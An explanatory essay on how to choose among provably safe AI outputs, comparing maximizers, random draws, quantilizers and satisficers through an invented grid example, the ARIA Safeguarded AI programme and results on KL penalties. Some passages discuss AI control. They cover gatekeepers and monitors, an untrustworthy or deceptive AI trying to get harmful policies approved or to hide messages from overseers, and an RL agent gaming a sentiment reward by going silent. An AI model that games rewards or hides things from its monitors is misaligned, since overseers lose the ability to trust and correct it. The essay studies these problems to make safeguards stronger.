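# Choosing among provably safe options: random draws, quantilizers and satisficing

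## Why a proof of safety does not settle which option to take

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for keeping AI systems safe by mathematical proof. An AI system's output takes effect only if a program verifies a proof that the output meets a written safety standard. Engineers already do something similar for some aircraft controllers and some cryptographic software.

Even with a proof of safety, a person or rule still has to choose an output, because in most problems worth handing to an AI, many outputs would meet the standard. If the written standard omits some kind of harm, choosing the output that performs best can be an efficient way of finding one that causes that harm. Researchers have therefore proposed milder rules, most of which add randomness to the choice or stop the search early.

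### What the proof covers

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named the approach and defined it formally in three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions change the world. Given a state of the world and an action, it returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next, because a single distribution can't represent uncertainties whose odds are unknown. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable, by assigning a number between 0 and 1 to each pairing of a world model with a policy (a complete rule for how the system acts). A verifier is an algorithm that computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the number lies in a range that people have declared permissible. In the strongest versions, the verifier also produces a proof certificate that a much simpler program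 can check, so nobody has to trust the AI that found the proof.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, a DeepMind team recently used AI agents to write a formal model of an Arm processor and of Linux processes, a specification of the cryptography in the messaging app Signal, and 5.3 million lines of machine-checkable proof about the compiled program. The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption* reports that the work covered only parts of the protocol, and that older versions of the code, with flaws that Signal has long since patched, failed to verify. This is a strong result about the cryptography, but it doesn't protect a user whose messages someone reads over their shoulder, because the model doesn't cover that.

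The proof guarantees only that, if the world behaves in one of the ways the model allows, the effects the specification covers will stay within the permitted limits.

The world model may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy that the verifier has proved safe over n steps should then meet the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For a week divided into 336 half-hour steps and an ε of 1 in 10,000, that is about 96.7%. But ε has to hold for the policy that actually runs, and an estimate from ordinary policies may be far too low for one that a search picked because the model predicted unusually good results for it.

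The specification may also leave out the harm. Dalrymple and colleagues place specifications on a scale from Level 0 (no specification) to Level 7, where the specification "completely encodes all things that humans might want, in all contexts". Any specification below Level 7 can have gaps. They also sketch a formal definition of harm, in which an event does harm if it causes an outcome worse than some default when an alternative would have led to a better one. This is a reasonable start, but the comparison takes place inside the model, so a freezing house cannot count as harm if the model has no variable for indoor temperature.

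### An invented power grid

Suppose an AI proposes weekly operating plans for an electricity grid. The grid and its numbers are invented, but the setting is close to real work. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes SAGEflex, a project on using learning agents to coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries across Great Britain, and attributes the industry's failure to adopt such agents to a lack of safety guarantees.

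An option is an action, plan or policy that the system could output and have people carry out. The generator is the system that proposes options, and the base distribution is the probability distribution they come from before anyone ranks them. In this example, the base distribution contains 1,000,000 equally likely plans. The specification limits voltage, frequency and the load on each line. Its writers did not think about how cold people's homes get, and 50 of the plans would switch off heat pumps during a cold spell for long enough to put frail people in hospital.

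The verifier passes 100,000 of the plans, which form the verified set. Of the 50 dangerous plans, 40 fail because they also happen to break a voltage or line limit, and the other 10 pass. Those 10 would do hidden harm, which is harm done by an option that passes verification because the specification or the world model omits that harm. One verified plan in 10,000 does hidden harm.

The operator also ranks the plans by a score for measured performance, here the forecast saving in running costs. The forecast may be wrong, and even a perfect one would cover only savings.

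### Why the top score offers no protection

Let h(x) = 1 if plan x does hidden harm and h(x) = 0 if it does not. A random draw from the verified set does harm with probability equal to the average of h, which is 0.0001. A maximizer instead takes the highest-scoring plan x\*, so its chance of harm is h(x\*), which is either 0 or 1. An average of 0.0001 over 100,000 plans means that 10 are harmful, and x\* could be one of them. Even if only one plan were harmful, it could be x\*. Knowing that harmful plans are rare therefore puts no upper limit on the risk of maximizing, unless there are none.

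This would matter little if score and harm were unrelated, since the top plan would then be harmful about as often as any other. In the grid, there is good reason to expect a connection. Demand on a cold evening is expensive to meet, so a plan that switches off heat pumps saves a lot of money compared with one that keeps homes warm. The specification already rules out other ways to save money, such as overloading a line, so the shortcuts left to a high-scoring plan are the ones the writers forgot to rule out.

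The maximizer's risk depends on how often a harmful plan outscores all the harmless ones. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each harmful verified plan has an independent one-in-ten chance of doing so. With 10 harmful plans among 100,000, the maximizer does harm with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, compared with 0.01% for the random draw. If a stronger generator supplies ten times as many plans of the same kind, 100 of 1,000,000 verified plans are harmful. If the one-in-ten chance still holds, the maximizer's risk rises above 99.99%, while the random draw's risk stays at 0.01%.

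Goodhart's law describes the general pattern, in which a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. Dalrymple and colleagues raise this problem for specifications. A measurable stand-in for harm may agree with human judgment in normal situations but diverge from it under optimization, so a specification may have to be very accurate if the AI is a strong planner. One response is to keep improving the specification, and they suggest using several at once, or conservative ones that reject many safe options to exclude the unsafe ones. This is worth doing because it shrinks the number of harmful plans in the verified set, but the maximizer is certain to be safe only when that number is zero. Nobody can confirm that it is, because the check would need the part of the specification that is missing.

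### Milder ways to choose

The alternatives give up some score so that the choice does not reliably land on a plan of the worst kind.

A random draw from the verified set ignores the score, so it uses none of the AI's knowledge about which plans are good. In the grid, it does hidden harm 1 time in 10,000.

A quantilizer ranks the options by score and draws at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution. With q = 1%, it draws from the 1,000 verified plans with the highest scores. All 10 harmful plans might be among them, so the risk of drawing a harmful plan is at most 1%. This bound is a special case of a general theorem.

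Best-of-n draws n options and takes the one with the highest score. The result is close to a random draw when n is small and approaches the maximizer's choice when n is very large.

A satisficer accepts an option whose score reaches a threshold and does not look for the best. The word comes from the economist Herbert Simon. In the simplest version, the operator goes through options one at a time and stops at the first that is good enough, so whoever decides the order has a lot of influence over which option is chosen.

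### What the proposals say about choosing

Dalrymple and colleagues give no rule for choosing among verified options. Any policy whose verified value falls in the permissible range meets their formal definition, which does not rank the policies within that range. They also leave open how developers produce the AI. A plan found by searching relentlessly for savings can carry the same certificate as one picked at random.

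They do address optimization pressure on the specification. A footnote requires the specification to be bounded, so that a system can satisfy it completely, "in order to relieve optimisation pressure". The idea is that an unbounded objective always offers a further gain to anyone who optimizes harder, while a bounded one can be fully met. This helps, but once an operator ranks the satisfactory plans by money saved, there is again something to optimize.

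The same approach became a funding programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, with David Dalrymple, known as davidad, as its first programme director. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding thesis, proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI that works out the consequences of another AI's actions and keeps it within agreed limits, and named electricity grid balancing as a possible early demonstration. He leans toward maximizing when choosing among safe options. He calls for systems that beat existing operations on performance as well as robustness, and for training methods that reach high performance subject to safety guarantees. One method he lists, probabilistic shielding, removes from training any action that the verifier would reject. This makes training more efficient because the learner doesn't try actions that could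 never run, and all its effort goes into searching for high scores inside the verified set.

The thesis includes a backup policy, with stronger guarantees and lower performance, that takes over when verification of the main policy fails. This does not protect against hidden harm, since a plan with hidden harm passes verification. Dalrymple also wants monitors that compare incoming data with the world model while the system runs. These could catch some modelling errors during the week, but a voltage monitor will not detect cold bedrooms.

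The closest thing to a milder rule comes from discussion of an earlier version of the plan, which Dalrymple called an open agency architecture. That version would judge each policy against a set of world models and require it to be safe under the worst of them. The hope is that for any harmful policy an untrustworthy AI tries to get approved, at least one model in the set exposes the harm, while enough ordinary probability remains for useful policies to pass. One commenter, summarizing the plan, noted that a system capable of finding a qualifying policy is also putting adversarial pressure on the theorem. The commenter reasoned that, if the hope is sound, there should be a toy example in which the only policies that satisfy the theorem carry out a new, milder kind of optimization, distinct from both accepting what is good enough and improving step by step on what one already has. By the commenter's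 account, Dalrymple agreed that this should be possible and planned to demonstrate it.

Neither version of the ARIA thesis contains such an example. It would also work differently from a quantilizer or a random draw. In the toy example, the theorem ensures mildness by excluding every policy that optimizes too hard, so any remaining policy is fine to run. Quantilizers and random draws are meant to limit the damage from harmful policies that the theorem fails to exclude.

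### Where the ARIA programme stands

The programme has changed direction since 2024. In the second programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Nora Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof because frontier AI had advanced faster than the programme expected. Ammann also judged that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The work is due to end in late 2027.

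As of late 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the total budget as £59 million and lists Dalrymple as technical advisor. The applications are now mainly in cybersecurity, where £22 million funds eight projects testing whether AI can help prove production-grade software and hardware secure. ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, which include power grids. But first-round projects, which should include SAGEflex, run to their scheduled end, and grid balancing is still listed as a possible demonstration.

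In the new thesis, Ammann writes that as verification scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so the remaining risk lies there. The programme is funding tools that help people audit both, for instance by surfacing edge cases and hidden assumptions. In the grid case, a good audit might well have found the heat pumps.

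## The risk that remains in a random draw from the verified set

In the grid example, a random draw from the verified set does hidden harm 1 time in 10,000. This probability is the residual risk, r. It also matters for quantilizers and best-of-n, which start from the same distribution and then let the score influence the choice.

Three quantities determine r. Let b be the probability that a draw from the whole base distribution would do harm of a kind the specification omits. Let s be the probability that a draw passes the verifier, and m the share of harmful options that pass. A draw is both harmful and verified with probability b × m, and dividing by s gives the probability of harm among the draws that pass:

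r = b × m / s

In the grid, b is 50 in 1,000,000, m is 10 in 50 and s is 1 in 10, so r = 0.00005 × 0.2 / 0.1 = 0.0001. An operator would rarely know m, which depends on how the verifier treats harms that nobody listed. But m can't exceed 1, so r is at most b/s, which here is 0.0005, five times the true figure. Mistakes by the verifier itself would add to the risk.

### When verification raises the risk

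A random draw from the unfiltered million plans has a 5 in 100,000 chance of being dangerous. The verifier removes 40 of the 50 dangerous plans, but it also removes 90% of the harmless ones. That leaves 10 dangerous plans among about 100,000, so the risk of hidden harm from a random draw doubles to 10 in 100,000.

By the formula, r is below b exactly when m is below s, that is, when harmful options pass less often than options in general. In the grid example, harmful plans pass twice as often as plans in general, 20% against 10%. If the verifier had rejected the same 40 dangerous plans but passed half of the million plans, r would be 10 in 500,000, or 2 in 100,000, and verification would have cut the risk by more than half.

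The numbers are invented, but the mechanism behind them is plausible. Switching off heat pumps on a cold evening reduces demand, which makes it easier to keep every line under its limit, so the dangerous shortcut also helps a plan meet the specification. In other settings, a reckless plan is reckless in every respect, and one that would hurt people in some unlisted way probably breaks a listed rule too.

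A very low pass rate is a reason for caution, but not a reason to stop verifying, since r counts only hidden harm and many of the rejected plans would have overloaded lines. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) studies an AI agent that makes decisions for a society, such as setting tax rates. The agent is made safe by giving zero probability to every action that can't be verified and scaling up the rest, which amounts to a random draw from the verified set. An action passes only if its estimated long-run benefit exceeds a floor by a margin that grows with the error in the world model. As the error grows, fewer actions pass, until none do and the agent stops. Shortly before that point, b/s guarantees almost nothing. If only 50 grid plans passed, the limit would be 100%, because those could be the 50 dangerous ones.

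### The ratio bound

A rule that uses the score makes some verified options more likely than a random draw would, and others less likely. Let p(x) be the probability that a random draw from the verified set gives option x, and w(x) the probability that the selection rule gives it. Suppose that w(x) is at most t × p(x) for every x, and let h(x) be 1 if x does hidden harm and 0 otherwise. Then

chance of harm = Σ h(x) w(x) ≤ Σ h(x) × t × p(x) = t × Σ h(x) p(x) = t × r

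The inequality holds term by term because h(x) is never negative, and the last sum is r by definition. So a rule with ratio bound t has at most t times the residual risk.

A random draw has t = 1. The 1% quantilizer makes each plan in its pool 100 times as likely as a random draw does, so t = 100 and the bound gives the same 1% limit as before. The maximizer puts all its probability on one plan, so t = 100,000 and the limit is 10, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. For the grid, the bound stops being useful at t = 10,000, where the limit reaches 1.

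The limit b/s follows from applying the same theorem to the verifier, which multiplies the probability of every passing option by 1/s and sets all others to zero.

The proof doesn't use the score, or any fact about which options are harmful, so the bound covers harms that nobody has thought of. The bound is a worst case, and the true risk may be far lower, but nobody can guarantee a lower risk without knowing more about the harm. If a rule makes some option more than t times as likely as the random draw does, and that option turns out to be the only harmful one, the rule's risk is more than t times r.

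The bound also requires that the rule never pick an option with p(x) = 0 under the base distribution, since no finite t covers such an option. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that no minimum performance can be guaranteed for a rule that breaks this requirement. Some real algorithms break it by adding a reward bonus for imitating people and then taking the single best action from a continuous range, where each exact action has probability zero under the human demonstrations.

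Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, prove a similar bound for someone who trusts some of several AI models without knowing which. Their algorithm draws a candidate output from a random model and looks up the probability that each model gives it. It is likely to accept the candidate only if the lowest of those probabilities are close to the average. After R failed rounds it returns nothing. For any set of unsafe outputs, the risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, where s is the number of models the user assumes to be safe. R corresponds to t, and the guarantee is useful only if the safe models' own risk is far below 1/R.

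They also ran a small test with 30 image prompts, in which one of three sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. Picking a source at random would return a doctored picture a third of the time. The algorithm never returned one, but at R = 1 it returned nothing for 37% of the prompts. By R = 4 it always returned a picture.

### When rare harms are enormous

The residual risk counts a plan that puts 20 people in hospital the same as one that puts 10,000 there. To weigh harms by size, replace h(x) with c(x), the amount of harm x does, which is zero or more. The same proof shows that the expected harm under the rule is at most t times the expected harm of a random draw. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announcement of Jessica Taylor's 2016 paper on quantilizers, gives this bound for two cases. Drawing from the top 10% causes at most 10 times the expected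 harm of a draw from the base distribution, and drawing from the top 1% causes at most 100 times.

Suppose that each of the ten harmful verified plans would put 20 people in hospital. A random draw then causes 0.002 admissions on average, and a rule with t = 100 causes at most 0.2 on average. If one of the ten would instead put 10,000 people in hospital, the residual risk and the 1% limit on the probability of harm stay the same, but the average rises to about 0.1 admissions per draw, and the limit on the average for t = 100 rises to about 10. Nearly all of this expected harm comes from one plan in 100,000, which a review of 3,000 random plans would miss 97% of the time.

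The proof requires that c(x) is never negative, so an operator can't use it to bound hidden harms minus hidden benefits. Carey considers the case where the effects that the score leaves out can be good as well as bad. Suppose they are at most +g for any action and average −k over the base distribution. Then g minus the hidden effect is never negative, so the ratio bound applies to it, and under the rule the hidden effects average at least −t × k − (t − 1) × g. With k = 0, g = 1 and t = 100, the hidden effects average zero in a random draw but could average −99 under the rule. If hidden benefits have no ceiling, only the plain random draw keeps a guarantee. A record in which public health is no worse than usual on average is therefore weak evidence for a rule with a large t, because some plans may be doing great harm while others do great good.

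### Estimating the residual risk by review

The direct way to estimate r is to draw n plans at random from the verified set and have experts check each for hidden harm. If the risk is r, all n plans are harmless with probability (1 − r)^n. For r = 0.3% and n = 1,000, this probability is about 5%. An operator who reviews 1,000 plans and finds no harm can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that r is below about 0.3%.

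The general shortcut is the rule of three, which comes from medicine. If an event has not occurred in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) restated the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications.

Supporting a limit of 1 in 10,000 on r takes about 30,000 clean reviews. At ten minutes each, that is 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of work for one person. Using the score to choose raises the number of reviews needed in proportion to t. With t = 100, keeping the risk below 1% requires r below 1 in 10,000, and therefore about 30,000 clean reviews. With only 1,000 clean reviews, the limit on the risk would be 30%.

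In the grid, reviewers who checked 1,000 plans would find no dangerous ones about 90% of the time, even though the verified set contains ten. If they checked 30,000, they would miss all ten only 5% of the time and would find three on average. Finding them is probably the best outcome, because the operator can then add indoor temperature to the specification. The new verified set would still need fresh reviews, since the writers will have patched the specification to exclude exactly the dangerous plans in the old sample.

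The 3/n figure is an upper limit, and the best estimate may be much lower. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging that had caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for its risk, although the old agent's known risk was 0.15%. If doctors start from the belief that the new agent probably resembles the old one, the 95% limit falls to 0.11%. Standard starting assumptions that statisticians call uninformative give limits ranging from 1.8% down to almost zero.

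A new AI generator has no earlier agent to base an estimate on, so 3/n seems the more defensible figure for the ratio bound. Overstating r is cautious in that bound, but not in every comparison. An operator who compares an inflated r for the AI's plans with a realistic figure for the existing human procedure could end up keeping the human procedure even though it is more dangerous.

We can also bound r indirectly, through b. *When to use quantilization* argues that people may leave a failure out of an objective but should rarely commit it themselves. If the base distribution imitates human operators, their history is therefore evidence about b. A thousand harmless weeks, about 19 years, puts b below 0.3%. Dividing by s = 0.1 gives a limit of 3% on r, ten times weaker than 1,000 direct reviews would give. But a record of real weeks can reveal harms that no reviewer would think to look for,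 if somebody traced their effects, such as hospital admissions, back to the grid.

A review can only count harms that the reviewers notice. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises anyone who reads that a drug caused no serious events to ask how many patients took part, for how long, and how thorough the search was. If reviewers catch a harmful plan with probability d, then n clean reviews limit d × r to 3/n, so the limit on r is 3/(n × d). With d = 10%, 30,000 clean reviews support a limit of 1 in 1,000. If the reviewers are grid engineers working from the same list of concerns as the specification's writers, d for cold homes may be close to zero, and more reviews will then help very little. Adding a doctor or a housing officer could help more than another 10,000 reviews. An operator can test reviewers by planting plans with known harms, but this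 measures d only for harms that somebody has already thought of.

For some harms, d is zero no matter how good the reviewers are. Kalai and colleagues cite mathematical results showing that even a superintelligent overseer cannot reliably detect certain hidden messages in text and images, or certain vulnerabilities planted in code, by inspecting the output alone. Accidental harms like the cold homes are unlikely to be undetectable in this way, but a generator trying to conceal something could exploit this limit.

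The sample also has to come from the conditions in which the system will run. Switching off heat pumps is harmless in July, so a summer review that finds no harm puts no limit on r in January.

### One rotten apple in a large heap

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, uses a heap of apples to show why random choice helps. If a large enough heap contains one rotten apple, "choosing randomly is still very likely safe", and nobody has to inspect any particular apple. The formal version assumes a trusted distribution under which the score overstates an option's true value by less than c on average. If an option is drawn at random from the top fraction f of that distribution, the score overstates its value by at most c/f in expectation. This is the expected-cost form of the ratio bound, with t = 1/f.

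The apple picture assumes that every apple is equally likely to be drawn, that a rotten one does limited damage, and that nothing further happens after one is eaten. But a generator may produce the same few plans most of the time, so that one bad plan carries a large share of the probability. One bad plan could also do far more damage than the rest, like an apple that could poison a city, so the formal version bounds the average error instead of counting apples. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove something close to the apple result for an agent that picks at random among states with a high observed reward. If few of those states are corrupt, the agent loses little true reward on average. But the guarantee can be much weaker when the agent can't stay where it is and has to spend much of its time travelling between good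 states.

Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate c. They also worry that lowering f could seem to improve performance until a possibly sudden failure. This could happen with the grid if the ten harmful plans all rank among the 100 best by savings and the same proportions hold every week. With f = 50%, the weekly risk is 10 in 50,000. With f = 1%, it is 10 in 1,000, and the operator still has about a 59% chance of getting through a whole year without harm. Encouraged by a year of good savings, the operator moves to f = 0.1%. The draw now comes from 100 plans, ten of them harmful, and the first harm occurs after ten weeks on average.

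## Choosing the distribution to draw from

The residual risk depends on the base distribution. In the grid example, r is 1 in 10,000 because the million plans are equally likely, and other probabilities for the same plans would give a different r. MIRI warns that quantilization depends strongly on how this distribution is specified. A good distribution makes plans with harms nobody specified very unlikely, while keeping useful plans likely enough for a selection rule to find.

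### A uniform distribution over a list

The simplest choice is the uniform distribution, which gives every option on a list the same probability. It needs no training data, and an auditor can check it by counting. Theorists also use it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), for example, uses it as the base distribution for its results on quantilizers.

The probability of drawing each plan depends on how the list is written. Suppose a grid has three plans: run the batteries, import power, or switch off heat pumps. The software may list the same plan several times with details that have no effect, such as different start times that the equipment ignores. Each entry counts in the draw, so a plan with more entries is more likely to be chosen.

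| How the format lists the plans | Battery entries | Import entries | Heat pump entries | Chance of switching off heat pumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One entry per plan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| Eight start times for switching off heat pumps | 1 | 1 | 8 | 80% |
| 98 equivalent orders for charging batteries | 98 | 1 | 1 | 1% |

The same thing can happen in the full grid. If the format lists each of the ten harmful verified plans 30 times, 300 of 100,290 entries are harmful. This raises r from 0.01% to 0.3% and the limit on the 1% quantilizer's risk from 1% to 30%. The ratio bound holds under both formats, but r differs.

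Engineers can merge exact duplicates, but it is much less clear what to do with two plans that differ by one minute in the charging of one battery. Continuous quantities have the same problem. Suppose a battery must take in 10 MWh, at any steady rate between 1 and 10 MW. A plan can specify either the charging time or the rate, and both formats describe the same schedules. A uniform draw between 1 and 10 hours gives a charging time over five hours 56% of the time, but a uniform draw between 1 and 10 MW does so only 11% of the time.

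The dependence is worst when the options are computer programs. If the draw picks each bit at random, a given program of n bits comes up with probability 2^−n, so a program ten bits shorter is 1,024 times as likely. The draw therefore favors a short program that switches everything off over a long one that sets a careful schedule for a million homes.

### Maximum entropy over the verified set

The entropy of a distribution, −Σ p(x) log p(x), measures how spread out it is. An operator could choose the distribution with the highest entropy over the verified set. If the set is finite and there are no other constraints on the distribution, this is the uniform distribution, which the random draw in the grid example already uses.

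There is a decent argument for the uniform distribution. If exactly one of N verified options is harmful and nobody knows which, the uniform distribution gives it probability 1/N. Any other distribution gives some option more than 1/N, and that option could be the harmful one. But N is a count of entries, so this argument also depends on the format. An operator could instead group plans by their physical effects and make the groups equally likely, but somebody then has to list the effects that matter, and may forget indoor temperature just as the specification's writers did.

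I would worry more about the size of the space. In a large space, most verified plans may be ones no engineer would consider, and drawing uniformly gives no reason to expect them to be harmless. Only reviewing samples would provide evidence that r is low.

### What people have actually done

Human behaviour is a useful basis for the distribution, since people avoid many harms without anyone listing them. In MIRI's example, an AI told to reduce cancer rates could do so by raising the rate of some other fatal illness. A distribution that weights actions by how likely a person is to take them makes that strategy very unlikely.

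Selecting records by score quickly leaves few to learn from. Carey tested quantilizers on recorded human play in three simulated tasks with flawed scores. He had 901 runs of a car stuck between two hills, 3,835 of a hopping robot and 380 of a pinball game. In all three tasks, the quantilizers had better true performance than a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the flawed score. Compared with imitating all the runs, imitating the top 1% did substantially better for the hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. The top 1% is about 38 runs for the hopping robot and about four for pinball. Carey notes that the theory assumes access to the human distribution itself, whereas the experiments had only samples from it.

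The best 1% of a 19-year grid record is about ten weeks. Many of those weeks would come from before most of the heat pumps were installed, and nobody can rerun an old plan in different weather. The record also covers only the powers that operators have had, so it is weak evidence about what they would do with direct control over every heating system in the country.

### A model that predicts people

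A model trained on the records can propose what an operator would do in this week's weather. A reader commenting on AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter objected that a very good predictor would predict the operator's action with near certainty, leaving almost nothing to sample. If the predictor is not very good, the reader argued, the spread in its predictions reflects the quirks of the learning algorithm more than anything about the operator.

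Suppose the predictor gives 99.9% probability to one plan. All other plans together have 0.1%, so even if they all score higher, at least 90% of the draws from a 1% quantilizer return the predicted plan. Only a much smaller q would make the quantilizer usually return something else, and those draws would consist almost entirely of the predictor's mistakes and plans the operator would choose only in rare moods.

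Shah replied that he had no great answer, but he suggested where a useful spread could come from. A person could have made many other plans, and often didn't because those plans never came to mind, not because they seemed bad. So one could vary the person's starting state and collect the actions that follow. For example, one could reorder the choices on a list, warm the room slightly, or have the person think of a few random words first. He acknowledged that this sometimes goes wrong, since changing the temperature makes a decision about whether to wear a jacket worse. He thought it would be fine in most cases, especially if designers used different variations for different domains.

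This seems right to me. In the grid example, asking what each of 50 operators would propose, while varying the day and the order of the forecasts, would give a real spread of sensible plans. But the choice of variations affects r, much as the list format did. For example, a simulated operator who has just been thinking about the budget will probably propose a plan that leaves homes colder.

### A pretrained language model

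A pretrained language model has learned to predict text, mostly written by people, and has had no further training to be helpful or safe. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests telling such a model that it is a good person who wants to accomplish the task, and letting it continue with a description of how. The plans are likely to be varied and recognizably human. The model can also compute the probability of any text by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens, the short pieces that make up text, so an auditor can check the ratio bound directly. The bound also holds for a plan with many possible wordings, because if no text is more than t times as likely as it is under the base distribution, no set of texts is either.

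The same post also describes several risks. The model might continue the text as somebody who isn't good but believes they are. Asking for an extremely capable person gets better plans but raises the odds of bad outcomes, such as a biologist whose beneficial invention also makes engineered pandemics more likely. Stronger selection yields stranger texts, perhaps including those of a deceptive AI posing as a human biologist. One reply to the post argues that the statistical trade-off matters less than whether the training distribution was safe. I agree, since no choice of t makes a distribution with a high r safe.

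Developers rarely deploy a pretrained model as it is. They usually train it further by reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards outputs that people or another model rate highly, and often add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, the average over the new model's outputs of log(new probability / old probability). If π₀(y) is the pretrained probability of output y, R(y) its reward and β the weight of the penalty, the best possible policy is

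π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

The distribution π that maximizes reward minus a KL penalty satisfies log π(y) = log π₀(y) + R(y)/β + a constant, where π₀ is the pretrained model, R is the reward and β is the weight on the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this by differentiating reward minus penalty with respect to each output's probability. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets it as updating a prior belief, with the pretrained model as the prior.

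So the training reweights the old distribution without removing anything from it. If a recognized harm lowers reward by 5β, its odds fall by a factor of e^5, or about 148. A harm that raters miss can become more likely. If they don't notice the cold homes and the savings give a harmful plan 3β more reward than the others, its odds rise by a factor of about 20, and an r of 0.01% becomes 0.2%. Safety training can therefore make the harms that raters know about rarer and others more common. The operator should sample the trained model, because a review of the pretrained model's plans is weak evidence about the trained model's r.

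### Why a small KL divergence is weaker than a ratio bound

*Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* places the two kinds of limit in one family, the Rényi divergences. The KL divergence is the average log ratio between the new and old probabilities, and penalizing it gives the exponential tilt. The divergence at the far end of the family is the largest log ratio, log t, where t is the ratio bound, and penalizing it gives a quantilizer.

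When r is small, limiting the largest log ratio gives a much tighter bound on risk than limiting the average log ratio, which is the KL divergence. With r = 0.01%, a rule whose largest log ratio is 1 nat (the unit for natural logarithms) has t = e, or about 2.7, so its risk is at most 0.027%. A policy whose average log ratio is 1 nat can do harm about 15.5% of the time, and one whose average is 9.2 nats can do harm every time.

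*Catastrophic Goodhart* shows how this can defeat the penalty when the reward contains errors. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare but not exponentially rare, some policies get arbitrarily high reward with no more real value than the base model. Raising an output's probability from a very small p to a small w adds about w × log(1/p) nats to the KL divergence and raises the average reward by w times the error. With heavy tails, the error grows faster than log(1/p) as the search moves to rarer outputs, so a policy can gain unlimited false reward within a fixed KL limit. With light-tailed errors this doesn't happen, and loosening the penalty can bring arbitrarily high real value.

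### Imitators in unprecedented situations

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024; published at a peer-reviewed conference in 2025) gives a reason to distrust even a very good imitator as the distribution to stay close to. The paper studies a Bayesian mixture, which averages the predictions of many hypotheses about how trusted people behave, weighting each by how well it fits the record of their behaviour. The idealized version includes every computable hypothesis and favours those with short programs.

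For any hypothesis about how grid operators behave, and any event that has never happened, such as a week below −20°C, there is a twin hypothesis that makes the same predictions until that event and afterwards predicts whatever actions earn nearly the most reward. The twin's program is slightly longer, since it must describe the event, the reward and one further number. If it is Δ bits longer, the twin starts with at least 2^−Δ of the original's weight. The record doesn't change this ratio, because the two have made identical predictions so far. When the cold week arrives, the imitator therefore still assigns the switch to reward-seeking a probability of at least 2^−Δ of the original's weight, even if no real operator would ever make that switch.

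Suppose Δ is 20 and the share is exactly 2^−20, about one in a million. A random draw from the imitator will almost never make the switch, and a rule with t = 100 makes it at most 1 time in 10,000. An RL agent with a KL budget of 14 nats can make it every time, once it encounters something new and easy to describe. The switch uses about 20 × 0.69 nats, once, and following the twin afterward adds no further KL divergence.

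More data helps very little. A longer record affects the bound only by making the remaining unprecedented events more complex. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest of these events grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

They also tested part of the argument on the pretrained version of Mixtral-8x7B, a language model. An RL agent played a teacher, and the unmodified model played a student. The agent earned reward when a separate program rated the student's replies as positive in sentiment. The unmodified model was also the base policy. Because a constant KL penalty was hard to tune, the team built an agent that could not exceed a fixed KL budget over a 256-token conversation.

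With a KL limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to have the teacher say nothing. A silent student counted as neutral, which gave half the maximum reward each time, and empty turns were short, so more of them fit in the conversation. Most of the KL divergence from the base model came at the start, because once both sides had been silent for a few turns, the base model also predicted more silence. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent did this only some of the time. In pairwise comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5-turbo chose the unmodified teacher over the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time and over the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time.

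If the base model matched its training data, a 10-nat budget would be enough for the agent to reach behaviour found in about 1 in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers would keep silent after a student's remark like "I didn't want to bother you", so they infer that the agent was exploiting the probability that the model gives to simple patterns. When the conversation was longer but the total budget was the same, empty replies were about as frequent as in the shorter one at 10 nats and more frequent at 20. A small KL divergence per token therefore gives little reassurance about a long plan.

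The experiment is small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the team discarded as insufficiently optimized. The silence was simple, but its simplicity did not come from being optimal, so the experiment doesn't test the claim that high-reward behaviour tends to have a short description. The theory also concerns an imitator that nobody can build. Still, the experiment supports the central step, in which an optimizer finds and amplifies simple behaviour that imitation failed to rule out.

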